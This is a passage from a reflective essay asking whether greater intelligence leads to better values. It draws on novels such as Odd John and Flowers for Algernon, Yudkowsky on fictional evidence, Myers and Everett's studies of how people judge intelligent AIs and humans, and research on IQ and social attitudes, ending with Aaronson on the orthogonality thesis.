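Readers learn about these crimes from a journalist who adores the criminal. Ewing (2023), in *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon*, notes that the journalist plays down murder, genocide, and the rape and vivisection of women, mentioning them so briefly that a reader could miss them. The acts trouble him, but he tells himself that the supernormals have greater moral insight, so if they feel justified they must be right. He lets John call him "Fido". Reviewers may have absorbed some of this attitude. Time called the policeman's death self-defence, reasoning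 that the policeman had caught John red-handed, though this was probably a joke.

The narrator undermines his own argument. In the opening chapter (published by Faded Page), he tells John that a cat may look at a king. John asks whether the cat can really *see* the king, and the narrator concedes that he knows almost nothing of the real John. If he cannot judge John, he has no more grounds for trusting him than ordinary people have for trusting Reynolds. John's inventions and telepathy are plenty of evidence that he is clever, but the narrator has no comparable evidence of his moral insight apart from John's confidence in it.

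Stapledon may not be simply mocking his narrator, though. He subtitled the book "A Story Between Jest and Earnest" and seems to take the colony's search for spiritual perfection seriously. An introduction on BingeBooks points out that the supernormals' music sounds like noise to ordinary ears, and suggests that the novel's main theme is similarly impossible to express. One could extend the comparison to ethics and argue that a higher morality would look like murder to us. But a person who dislikes the music isn't harmed by it, whereas the islanders are killed. They also have a claim to be heard about whether they should die, even if they can't understand the higher morality.

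The novel gives little evidence about whether intelligence made John like this, because he has the same powers from birth and there is no earlier John with an ordinary mind to compare him with. The other supernormals also differ from one another. They include a musician who has gone mad and a woman in Paris born in 1765, and neither spends their life founding colonies.

### What Charlie learns about his friends

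*Flowers for Algernon* shows one person before and after enhancement. Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, has an operation that has already made a mouse called Algernon much cleverer. He records the results in his diary. For a few months he is more intelligent than the scientists who treated him, but then his mind declines.

Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024) focuses on a conference where Professor Nemur, who leads the project, is explaining what might have caused Charlie's disability. Charlie interrupts to ask about a recent article in an Indian journal that refutes much of what Nemur has said. The scientists have not read it because nobody has translated it into English. Charlie questions them about other languages, grows angrier, and decides that they are frauds pretending to be geniuses. *Reactor* interprets this as an attempt to dominate a class of people who once looked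 down on him. In this interpretation, every advance in knowledge gives people a new position of superiority from which to despise someone else.

Charlie's resentment is understandable, and he has reason to care what Nemur has read, since his future depends on whether the operation will last. But his contempt also rests on a mistake. Because he now learns languages easily, he assumes that people who have not learned one are lazy or dishonest, when in fact they have ordinary minds and limited time. Hume would have considered this an error that better reasoning can correct.

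Before the operation, Charlie likes the men he works with and thinks they like him. Once he is cleverer, he is hurt to discover that they were making fun of him. The men don't accept the new Charlie either, and in the novel nearly everyone at the bakery where he works signs a petition to get rid of him.

At his most intelligent, Charlie does more for other people than *Reactor*'s account suggests. When a boy with a disability drops some dishes in a restaurant, the customers laugh, and Charlie finds himself laughing too. Then he remembers what he used to be and shouts at them to leave the boy alone. He goes on to do research that might help people like himself. When Algernon begins to deteriorate, Charlie works out that the more the operation raises intelligence, the faster the gain disappears. Although this is terrible news for him, he makes sure the scientists publish it so that they will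 not operate on others without knowing.

None of Stapledon's supermen would have cared about the boy in the restaurant. Unlike them, Charlie remembers being the weaker party. He could have recognized the boy's humiliation by intelligence alone, but he would not have minded so much if he had never been humiliated himself.

Keyes blames much of Charlie's arrogance on uneven development. Charlie's intellect grows within weeks, but he still has the feelings of an adolescent with a frightening childhood, and he panics when he tries to make love to Alice Kinnian, his former teacher. In the novel he comes to see that he has grown arrogant and self-centred, and he argues that intelligence without affection leads to mental and moral breakdown. Keyes is warning against one-sided growth, but he also suggests that Charlie's reflection was starting to check his temper when his mental decline began, so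 he might have become kinder with more time.

One of his aims, to be liked, hardly changes. It was why he wanted to be clever, and he still has it when he is a genius and after he has lost nearly everything he learned.

### Prisoners who had already refused

The characters of *Camp Concentration* break with their culture before they become brilliant. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, they are deserters and conscientious objectors. The American fascists who run their prison, Camp Archimedes, inject them with Pallidine, a drug that enormously increases their ability to learn and soon kills them. The prisoners eat well, can have any book or laboratory equipment they ask for, and spend much of their time on philosophy and amateur theatre.

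Louis Sacchetti, an imprisoned poet, arrives to write reports on the prisoners. He is later given the drug too, though a reader commenting on *Reactor*'s article recalls hints that the authorities had been using him as a subject all along. The prisoners had rejected the state before they were given the drug, so their greater intelligence cannot have caused the rejection. The state is also responsible for most of the harm, since it is slowly killing them to find out what they will think of.

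#### Whether knowledge leads to despair

In the second half of the novel, a scientist named Skilliman takes over the project and argues with Sacchetti about whether life is worth living. According to *Reactor*, Skilliman argues that the more we learn about the universe, the more it resembles an immense concentration camp, in which creatures kill and eat each other until they die. In his view, intelligence cannot change this and only makes the prisoner more aware of the walls. Art is no comfort to him either, and he says Milton wrote better about hell than about heaven because hell is closer to the facts. Sacchetti grows cleverer by the day but cannot answer him, and comes to think that art only passes the time and does not redeem it.

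This is the book's best evidence that greater intelligence changes what someone cares about, because Sacchetti had lived for poetry. But he loses the argument in a prison, while a drug is destroying his body. Many people of ordinary intelligence would find life pointless there. *Reactor* compares the debate with Cormac McCarthy's play *The Sunset Limited*, in which a college professor argues for the same conclusion against the man who has just stopped him from killing himself. The professor also wins, and leaves to try again. His intelligence is well within the human range, so this kind of despair does not require enhanced intelligence.

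Skilliman's reasoning also has a gap. Even if he is right about how much suffering there is, the facts lead to despair only in a mind that already wishes they were different. The same facts would appal someone who cared about suffering, please a sadist, and leave Greco looking for patterns in them. Skilliman does seem to wish they were different, because he fires his last bullet at the stars in the final gunfight, and a man to whom nothing mattered would have had no reason to do that.

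Sacchetti survives because a fellow prisoner, Mordecai, helped invent a device for exchanging minds. Mordecai, whom everyone believes dead, has moved into the body of a general who oversees the prison. *Reactor* admires this as a last piece of human ingenuity, but it also left the general's mind in a dying body. The exchange was arguably self-defence, since the general was helping to kill the prisoners, but the brilliant prisoners who escape Camp Archimedes are not morally innocent.

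As his health returns, Sacchetti decides that even his mind cannot comprehend the whole universe, and that he still has much to discover, both beautiful and terrible. According to *Reactor*, optimism wins here by embracing illogic. That seems unfair to Sacchetti, because it is logical to withhold judgement on a universe one has barely examined. His conclusion is also a good answer to Challis, who feared there would be nothing left to learn.

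### Distorted values or an intolerant culture

The causes of conflict that run through these stories take quite different forms in each.

| | Victor | John | Charlie | The prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt | For books and beliefs, without pride | For the human species | For experts he wrongly thinks dishonest | For the state, before the drug |
| Isolation | Never meets an equal | Ends when he finds other supernormals | Before and after the operation | From the outside world, not from each other |
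| Uneven development | Logic without sympathy | An adult mind in a boy's body | Adult intellect, adolescent feelings | The mind grows as the body fails |
| Despair | Challis's more than his own | Little sign of it, even in the colony's suicide | As his mind declines | Sacchetti's, for a time |
| Persecution | From the age of four | After he has killed | Mockery, then a petition | From the start |

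Victor never finds anyone who can talk to him as an equal, and he cares for nobody, but he hurts nobody on purpose. John does find his equals, and the killing gets worse. Railton's account of how children learn to care about others would instead lead us to expect isolation to be the most likely cause of harm. A group whose members all think that outsiders do not count can do more damage than one lonely child, because it has more power and nobody in it objects. Company makes people better only if it includes people who disagree with them or people they might hurt.

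Contempt does not predict harm very well either. Charlie is ruder to the scientists than Victor is to Challis, yet he spends his last good months working to help other people. He thinks badly of the scientists but never concludes that they have no rights. John concludes that human beings have none, and he has the power to act on that belief.

*The Hampdenshire Wonder* and *Camp Concentration* are mainly about cultures that cannot tolerate difference. Victor would probably have lived to grow up in a kinder village, though as an odd and ungrateful child, and Sacchetti would have gone on writing poems under a decent government. In *Flowers for Algernon*, Charlie and the people around him share the blame. His workmates treated him cruelly both before and after his intelligence increased, but the scientists did not deserve everything he said to them, and he would probably have been hard to live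 with for a while in any society. His sudden brilliance distorted his judgement of other people, but he still wanted their affection and defended someone weaker.

*Odd John* is therefore the only one of the four in which a superior mind has plainly monstrous values, by almost any standard but its own. In a more tolerant England, John might not have needed to steal, and the policeman might have lived. The islanders would still have died, though they had done nothing to him except live where he wanted to live. But John probably did not need a superior mind to think as he did. He believed that a higher kind of being, with a higher purpose, could dispose of the people already on an island. European settlers of ordinary intelligence had taken islands and whole continents on the same principle, with the approval of many of their countrymen, so John's worst act hardly breaks with his culture.

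## What stories can show and what readers expect

Stapledon could have written a John Wainwright who spared the islanders, and *Odd John* would then have seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Stories may therefore not be evidence about enhanced minds at all.

### Stories as thought experiments

In Julien Crockett's interview *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (2025), Chiang says that when an idea keeps coming back to him, he looks for a philosophical question it might illuminate. He thinks philosophers' thought experiments often feel like science fiction because they need a big departure from reality to bring out the issue. Even the trolley problem, supposedly set in the real world, is extremely artificial, since real life has safeguards to prevent such situations.

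The artificiality is useful because it removes distractions. Someone might believe that two people who understood each other completely would come to agree. The two men in Chiang's "Understand" come close to that and still disagree, so the believer has to explain why. Perhaps one of the men has missed a fact, or perhaps the belief assumes, without saying so, that both men cared about the same things to begin with. A story can expose an assumption like that even though its characters are invented.

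Stories are less reliable as proof that something is possible. In Chiang's "Division by Zero" (1991), a mathematician discovers that mathematics is inconsistent. Almost no mathematicians expect this to happen, yet readers can easily follow the story, because a story can leave out the details that would reveal an impossibility. "Understand" therefore shows only that we can conceive of brilliant minds with opposed ends at the level of detail Chiang supplies.

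Chiang himself objects to hypothetical cases that take the disputed point for granted. A woman once asked him whether, if AI made better art than people, we should reject it to protect artists' livelihoods. He refused to accept the premise because they were debating whether AI could make better art. Someone who thinks that great intelligence brings good values can refuse, for the same reason, to accept that someone like Greco could exist.

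### Generalising from fiction

Even if an enhanced mind like Greco's is possible, the story is not evidence of how common such minds would be. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, argues that a story is never a rational forecast, because it contains no probabilities. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a weapon into an alien spacecraft, and it is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A whole novel written this way would be hard to enjoy, so the author has to choose one outcome, even when the characters do not know what will happen.

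Yudkowsky thinks that people treat the events of a film as if they had happened on some other planet, even though few believe that the film is a prophecy. When they hear about connecting brains to computers, for example, they wonder whether the future will contain the Borg of *Star Trek*, cold beings who are part human and part machine. They do not ask how anyone would know that such a connection makes people less kind. Yudkowsky admits to a similar mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants would not make people much more intelligent, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional person.

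Stories also narrow the range of answers that people consider. Readers of "Understand" may naturally ask whether enhanced people would be more like Greco or Reynolds. But if an enhanced person were equally likely to have any of 1,024 sets of values, the chance of having one of these two men's would be about 0.2 per cent. Yudkowsky argues that most of the effort in answering such a question goes into finding the possibilities that deserve attention, and that people who start from a film skip this step.

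### Writing a mind better than one's own

In the 1960s Vinge proposed a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", his story about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence. The sequel would have given a human the same enhancement. According to Chiang, whose account Classics of Science Fiction repeats, the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it on the grounds that nobody could write such a story.

The blogger at Classics of Science Fiction calls this silly. Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before anyone went to space, and had already printed novels about superhumans. We may be unable to imagine being a dog, but we can work out what a dog can perceive by studying its senses. Similarly, an author could describe a superior mind by what it notices and does.

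This is a good reply about abilities. An author can spend a month on an answer that the character gives in a second, and can let the character predict an ending the author has already planned. But neither trick gives the character better moral judgement than the author has. If there are moral truths that no human has thought of, no human author can give them to a character. When Greco examines his whole mind and never asks whether he should want something other than patterns, the limit may be Chiang's rather than that of an enhanced mind. Similarly, Banks could only make his Minds kind in ways he could imagine.

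An author can still show such a mind from outside, as Stapledon does through a narrator who takes John's moral insight on trust, but then the reader has to take it on trust too. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction complains that readers must do the same with the intelligence of many fictional supermen, and finds some of the hero's leaps of logic in A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A* silly.

### Why so many geniuses are cold

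Stories need conflict, and a cruel genius creates more of it than a kind one. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's related remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although this may be much more likely than a heroic victory over invading robots.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that resentment is another reason. People dislike the idea of being a minor part of evolution, and because they see evolution as cruel, they half expect a race of geniuses to treat them cruelly. One of its examples is John Taine's *Seeds of Life* (1931), in which a radiation accident turns a laboratory technician into a handsome, glowing and merciless supermind. The technician was already surly before the accident, so even in his case the change may have magnified motives he already had.

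Writers may also assume that a gain in one ability requires a loss elsewhere. In an extract that (Roughly) Daily reprints, Chiang observes that Beresford could have made Victor Stott an athlete as well as a genius. Beresford instead followed a convention, perhaps begun by H. G. Wells, in which evolution leads to giant brains and feeble bodies. The cold genius might come from a similar assumption that gaining intelligence means losing sympathy.

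A resentful author can still be right, so none of this proves that enhanced people would be kind. But it does mean that fiction would contain many cold geniuses whether or not they would be common in reality. If only 10 per cent of enhanced people were cruel, but authors were ten times as likely to write about a cruel one as a kind one, about 53 per cent of the enhanced characters in fiction would be cruel. Even this example overstates how much fiction can tell us, because it assumes that authors choose from real cases, and there are none.

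### What people infer from intelligence

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found that people mostly expect greater intelligence to make a mind warmer, the reverse of what these stories would lead them to expect. They ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in all.

Four pilot studies asked only about AI. In one, the more intelligent AI had made a breakthrough in vaccine research. Because this was a good deed as well as a sign of intelligence, the later studies described intelligence in general terms. The five main studies, with participants from the United Kingdom, compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. Some participants read that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI as either extremely high or very low in intelligence. Others read that Tom or OmegaAI had gone from very low to superhuman intelligence, Tom by taking a pill and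 OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning.

In the first main study, participants rated the highly intelligent agents as more moral, and intelligence accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in these ratings. In the second, the sudden rise in intelligence increased Tom's morality rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

"Moral" could mean only that the agent understands morality, so the last three studies asked about understanding and motivation separately. Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has, which is close to Bostrom's definition. *Moral competence* covered knowing moral norms, predicting whether an action would turn out well or badly, and explaining why it was right or wrong. *Moral motivation* covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

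Participants expected greater intelligence to bring both more moral competence and more moral motivation. In the first of these studies, the level of intelligence accounted for about 50 per cent of the variation in ratings of moral competence and 16 per cent for moral motivation. The expectation about competence is reasonable on any view, because an agent that is good at prediction should be able to predict what people will condemn. Bostrom warns against inferring moral motivation from intelligence, but participants did so even though the definition they had just read referred only to success in reaching goals.

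The table shows how participants in the other two studies thought a leap to superhuman intelligence would affect each agent. In one study they rated the agent before and after the leap, and in the other they said directly how much the leap would change it. Each figure is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A value of 0.2 is a small effect, and 1 is a large one.

| | OmegaAI, before and after | Tom, before and after | OmegaAI, asked directly | Tom, asked directly |
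|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | +1.07 | +0.56 | +0.92 | +0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | +1.05 | +0.12 (may be chance) | +0.78 | +0.22 |
| Danger | −0.17 | +0.29 | +0.46 | +0.20 |

### Trust and danger

Greater intelligence made people trust OmegaAI much more but Tom hardly any more. Myers and Everett suggest that people find it less natural to imagine a cruel machine than a cruel man. When a machine behaves badly, people may think it has failed to understand morality, which greater intelligence would correct. A simpler possibility is that people call a machine trustworthy partly because it works, and a machine of very low intelligence does not work well.

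The results on danger are less consistent. Participants rated OmegaAI about as dangerous when it was described from the start as highly intelligent as when it was described as unintelligent. The small fall in the table's first column is weak evidence of a difference, because Myers and Everett found that the data fit about equally well with no change. But participants they asked directly said the leap in intelligence would make OmegaAI more dangerous but also more trustworthy.

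Those two answers are compatible. A surgeon knows more ways to kill than a stranger with a knife but is also more trustworthy. Myers and Everett think that intelligence makes an agent seem more capable of harm but less inclined to do it, and that the balance varies from study to study. In the last study, participants who expected a larger gain in moral motivation tended to expect less danger and be more trusting. When Myers and Everett held expected motivation constant, participants who expected a larger gain in moral competence were slightly less trusting, which makes sense if they were thinking of someone like a con artist. These are only correlations, though, and the one for competence is weak.

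In the *halo effect*, people who notice one good quality in someone assume that the person has others. Myers and Everett argue that this cannot fully explain the results, because the effects were uneven. For example, making Tom more moral raised his intelligence rating by 0.55 points, more than twice as much as making him more intelligent raised his morality rating. This rules out a halo effect that raises all ratings equally, but not one that is stronger for qualities that seem related.

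Myers and Everett call the inference a "moral illusion", but it might usually hold, and the orthogonality thesis leaves that possibility open. They acknowledge this, noting that today's more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgements, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training. They worry that people who credit intelligence instead will see less need for that training.

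The participants were mostly British. They rated brief descriptions of imaginary agents, so we do not know how they would treat a real machine. They were also not told what kind of AI OmegaAI was. The main studies compared very low with very high intelligence, which is a more serious limit for the orthogonality question because the results do not show whether people expect a superhuman mind to be better than an ordinary one.

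### Why brain implants seem worse

Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues did look at that upper range in *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (2022). In six experiments, people read about brain implants. Most of the implants improved memory, and the others improved general intelligence or emotional stability. Participants generally approved of implants that relieved an ailment, and even of those that brought someone up to the best human performance, but they were more opposed to superhuman enhancement. Myers and Everett say the study linked superhuman ability to being seen as immoral and less than fully human, which they consider the opposite of their own findings.

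They suggest that enhancing a human being offends people's sense of what is pure and natural, while building a better machine does not. This has some support, as Koverola and colleagues found the strongest opposition among people who are easily disgusted by sexual matters and who attach moral importance to loyalty, authority and purity. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* adds that people widely regard the brain as the seat of identity and moral agency, and reports that people were less willing to use brain–computer links that improve thinking than ones that improve movement or the senses.

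But Tom is human, and his pill was as artificial as any implant. Yet participants expected him to care more about doing right after he took it. Disgust at unnatural enhancement can explain the difference between Tom and the people with implants only if a pill disturbs people much less than brain surgery does. That may well be true, since most people have taken pills.

The two teams also asked different questions. Koverola and colleagues measured whether people approved of the implants, thought them fair, and dehumanised those who had them. Myers and Everett asked people what the agent would be like. A spectator can think it wrong for a sprinter to take a banned drug without expecting him to be unkind to his children. Dehumanisation is closer to a judgement of character, because people may expect someone who seems less than human to lack human sympathies, but it is still not a prediction of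 what that person will want.

Tom's starting point may matter just as much. He begins with very low intelligence, so his pill is a treatment as well as a boost, and people in the implant experiments approved of treatment. Suppose people expect someone's moral motivation to rise by 2 points between very low and ordinary intelligence, then fall by 1 point between ordinary and superhuman. A study that compared only the two ends would record a rise of 1 point and miss the fall. Researchers could test this with versions of the story in which Tom starts with ordinary intelligence and reaches a superhuman level through a pill, an implant or years of study. They could then ask participants whether he was right to do it and what he would care about afterwards.

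Koverola and colleagues also found that people with more exposure to science fiction approved more of brain implants. If stories about cold geniuses taught readers to fear enhancement, we would expect the opposite. But people who already like the idea of brain implants may be more likely to read science fiction.

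## What is known about intelligence and values in people

Psychologists can test children's intelligence and ask about their values decades later, though they can't make anyone superhuman, as the pill did to Tom. Intelligence tests mainly measure reasoning, vocabulary and memory, which is fairly close to intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense. The measures of values are cruder, mostly questionnaires about politics and social attitudes. A person's opinion of working mothers, for example, is only indirect evidence of what that person wants for its own sake.

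### Bright children and their adult opinions

Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, compared intelligence at age 10 with social attitudes at age 30 in 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970. People who opposed racism also tended to support working women, hold liberal views on social questions and trust the democratic political system, so Deary and his colleagues treated these attitudes as signs of a single trait. This trait was strongly associated with childhood intelligence in both men and women. Educational qualifications accounted for part of the association, but the social class of people's jobs accounted for none of it.

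In *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, Hodson and Busseri (2012) studied prejudice in two British samples totalling 15,874 people. Those who had scored lower on intelligence tests as children expressed more racism as adults, largely because they were more likely to hold conservative views. One sample was the same 1970 cohort, so this was only partly an independent check on the earlier result.

The association is weaker when researchers combine many studies. *Politics and IQ* (Dolan, 2025) reviews a decade of this research, including a 2015 meta-analysis by Emma Onraet and colleagues. Their average correlations are listed below, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship.

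| | Studies | People | Correlation with cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing social attitudes | 67 | 84,017 | −0.20 |
| Prejudice | 23 | 27,011 | −0.19 |

The correlation of −0.19 between test scores and prejudice is consistent but small. If you picked two people at random, the one with the higher test score would be less prejudiced about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

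Family background might explain both the scores and the attitudes, since some parents read to their children and also teach them tolerance. Tobias Edwards and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing siblings. According to Dolan, the sibling with the higher IQ was more likely to hold liberal views. What siblings share therefore can't explain the link alone, though differences in their friends, teachers or reading still might.

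Personal values are closer to final goals than political opinions are. Jeromy Anglim and Andrew Marty studied ten such values, including power, pleasure, tradition and benevolence, and expected most to be only weakly linked to intelligence. PsyPost reports that more intelligent people tended to value benevolence and directing their own lives. This finding gives the improvement view some support, though people who say they value kindness do not always act kindly.

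An article on Good Authority, a politics website, lists three possible explanations for the result of Deary's study. Intelligent people may be better at forming their own open-minded opinions. They may read more, and so come across unconventional ideas more often. Or they may be better at recognising which views to keep from a researcher.

### Wider values or approved ones

By 2000, when the people in Deary's study were 30, British schools, broadcasters and employers officially disapproved of racism, and trust in the democratic system was a conventional attitude. A quick learner could have picked up these views because they were the accepted ones, just as the slave merchant's grandson would have learned at school that selling captives was lawful.

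The *cultural mediation hypothesis* holds that intelligent people are better at working out which values their society rewards and what they would gain by adopting them. They may still be sincere, since someone who adopts an opinion because respectable people hold it may come to believe it completely.

The hypothesis grew out of *Are high-IQ individuals deficient in common sense?* (2010), in which Woodley considers how a person's situation can affect the direction of the link between IQ and political attitudes. Woodley was responding to Bruce Charlton's *Clever sillies* (2009), which argued that very intelligent people often have foolish ideas outside their own field. Woodley found no hard evidence for Charlton's explanation, but suggested that some fashionable beliefs among educated people serve as costly signals of altruism. In a short commentary, *Intelligence, competitive altruism, and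 "clever silliness" may underlie bias in academe* (2017), Madison, Dutton and Stern similarly argue that intelligence may help academics understand the benefits of conforming and justify their biases. They expect a surge of research on these mechanisms.

Comparing societies should help to decide between the explanations. If intelligence widens people's values, intelligent people should be more tolerant than others in their society almost everywhere. If it helps them learn approved values, the link should weaken or reverse where those values are intolerant. The sociologist Frederick Weil found something like the second pattern in a 1985 comparison of antisemitism in several Western countries. More schooling went with more liberal attitudes in established liberal democracies, but the link was weaker, absent or sometimes reversed in countries without a long liberal tradition. However, Weil measured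 education, and schools teach values as well as attracting able pupils, so the link between schooling and tolerance could vary between countries even if the effect of intelligence did not.

More direct comparisons are scarce. PsyPost (2016) describes research in 33 countries that found a lower correlation between social conservatism and intelligence than earlier work had. This fits the cultural mediation hypothesis, but the questionnaires may also work less well in some languages, which would weaken any correlation.

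Edwards found that more intelligent people in his recent American data were less conservative about taxes and spending, while older data had shown the opposite. He concluded that the effect of intelligence on people's beliefs probably depends on their environment and culture.

Self-interest also plays a part. Jedinger and Burger, whose 2021 study Dolan describes, pooled 19 articles and found that more intelligent people were on average slightly more conservative about economics, though the results varied greatly. In an American survey, they found two opposing influences. More intelligent people tended to earn more, and people who earned more tended to favour free markets. But more intelligent people also had less need for certainty, which went with less economic conservatism. The first influence fits Hume's view, because a well-paid lawyer who objects to high taxes may have the same goal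 as a poorly paid cleaner, which is to have enough money.

In another study by Edwards and colleagues, verbal ability predicted social and political attitudes about twice as well as non-verbal ability, even between siblings and after allowing for education. If planning and prediction widened people's values by themselves, it would be surprising for non-verbal ability to matter so much less. This difference favours cultural mediation, because people absorb a culture's ideas mostly through words. But they also learn through words what other people's lives are like, so an advocate of the improvement view could explain it as well.

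In the late 1980s, German researchers tested more than 7,000 schoolchildren and matched those with IQs of at least 130, by sex and family background, with children whose scores were near 100. Krolo, Sparfeldt and Rost, in *Exploring exceptional minds*, compared 87 of the gifted group with 71 of the others about 35 years later. Petrova (2026) reports in *High IQ men tend to be less conservative than their average peers* that both groups placed themselves near the political centre and did not differ in their support for socialism, liberalism or free markets. Gifted men were less attached to tradition than other men, but there was no such difference among women.

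The German result conflicts with the meta-analysis less than it seems to. If the true correlation between intelligence and an attitude were 0.20, two groups 30 IQ points apart would differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. A study with groups of 87 and 71 people would miss a difference of that size about three times in ten. But even a study this small should have detected a very large effect of high intelligence on people's politics.

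The cultural mediation hypothesis can explain almost any result unless researchers say in advance whose approval matters, because a person belongs to several cultures. A professor in a conservative town could be conforming to the university if liberal, or to the town if conservative. The hypothesis also has trouble explaining people like Bentham, who worked out an opinion of the law on sex between men that hardly anybody at the time would have approved of. But he never published his essay on the subject, so he evidently saw some benefit in conforming.

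### Whom clever people dislike

Most research on prejudice asks about groups such as ethnic minorities and gay people. Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford studied a wider range of groups. According to ScienceBlog's *Cognitive ability varies, but prejudice is universal*, they found that cognitive ability predicted which groups people disliked, but not consistently how prejudiced they were. People with lower scores were cooler towards groups they saw as liberal or unconventional, and towards groups whose members had not chosen to belong, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher scores were cooler towards conservative and conventional groups, such as Christian fundamentalists and big business. In *Intelligence and Prejudice*, Stewart-Williams takes this to mean that intelligent people are just as prejudiced as everyone else.

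Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity*, extended this work using American election surveys from 2012 (5,783 participants) and 2016 (4,122). Participants took a ten-word vocabulary test, a common stand-in for general intelligence, and rated more than 20 groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Higher scorers felt about as warmly towards groups in general as lower scorers did, but they favoured groups on their own side more. The table gives the estimated gap between participants' warmth towards the most liberal group possible and the most conservative, for those scoring one standard deviation below and above the average.

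| | Lower ability, 2012 | Higher ability, 2012 | Lower ability, 2016 | Higher ability, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals' preference for liberal groups | 12° | 38° | 30° | 51° |
| Conservatives' preference for conservative groups | 34° | 44° | 34° | 33° |

Liberals with higher cognitive ability were more partisan in both surveys, but conservatives with higher cognitive ability were more partisan only in 2012. Cassario and colleagues suggest that people have to know which groups are on which side before they can resent their opponents, and that people with higher cognitive ability are more likely to know. For example, a farmer can't dislike a lobbying group that wants to abolish his subsidy if he has never heard of it. If he comes to understand politics better, he may start to dislike the group even though what he wants hasn't changed.

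Cassario's team also looked at *cognitive reflection*, the habit of checking an answer that comes quickly to mind but is wrong. It was unrelated to political animosity among 3,498 people. It seems that the ability to understand politics matters here but carefulness does not.

These findings do not quite establish that more intelligent people are morally as prejudiced as others. A feeling thermometer scores coldness towards a race the same way as coldness towards a political movement. But people choose their politics and can defend them, and some movements deserve to be disliked. By most independent standards, it is worse to dislike someone for their ancestry than for their opinions, and the more intelligent participants did better on that measure, though they did no better by the standard that people should be warm to everyone.

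### Reasoning that favours one's own side

People show *myside bias* when they judge evidence more favourably because it supports what they already believe or want. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found this bias among American students. They told some students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in the other vehicle in a collision, and about 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. When the dangerous car was an American Ford, only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher scores on college entrance tests were no less biased than the rest.

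Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed this and other research in 2013 and concluded that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence. This is surprising because intelligent people do better on many other tests of reasoning. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense*, Stanovich uses the word *dysrationalia* for the failure to think and act rationally despite high intelligence. The 2013 review supports Schwitzgebel and Ellis's claim that intelligence gives little protection against rationalising, but not their suggestion that it might make rationalising worse.

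An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues seemed to support that suggestion too. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75 per cent of the people who used the cream and 84 per cent of those who didn't, so patients did better without it. Many people conclude that the cream works because they see that 223 is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Kahan's team also swapped the column headings for some participants, so the correct answer sometimes favoured gun control and sometimes counted against it.

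People who were good with numbers usually did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate ones. Kahan called this *motivated numeracy*. He proposed that people accept the easy reading of the table when they like it, and do the harder calculation only when they don't. Less numerate people cannot do the calculation, so they have less opportunity to use it selectively.

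Attempts to repeat the finding have mostly confirmed the bias, but not that it is stronger in people who are better with numbers. Thérèse Lind and colleagues gave 1,015 Swedish adults similar tables about refugees and crime. Compared with people who had a global outlook, people who identified mainly with their nation were 18 percentage points more likely to read the tables correctly when the numbers linked refugees with more crime, and 20 points less likely when the numbers linked refugees with less crime. But this bias was weaker among people who were better with numbers, the reverse of Kahan's result. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues, published in 2021, also found that politics affected people's answers, but it did not firmly support the idea that numeracy increases the effect.

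Even Kahan's original result doesn't necessarily mean that numerate people were dishonest with themselves. If you have good reasons to believe that a law reduces crime and a table seems to contradict them, it makes sense to check the table again, just as a chemist would check a thermometer that showed ice at boiling point. But people can also recheck all the evidence they dislike and none of the evidence they like, and it is hard to tell from a single experiment whether they are doing this.

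### Scientists and the Nazi state

Questionnaires are weak evidence of what people do when a government asks them to take part in murder. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. He accepts that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but says they were "mostly mediocrities" who resented better colleagues such as Max Planck and David Hilbert. He counts the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. The Allies, by contrast, had dozens of Einstein's peers, including Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi, John von Neumann and Alan Turing.

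Aaronson thinks that separating intelligence from good ends usually takes some effort, though he does not deny that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. He therefore proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in place of full orthogonality. He argues that anyone who believes education improves people's goals cannot accept the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. But he concedes that the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan had never learned to make nuclear weapons.

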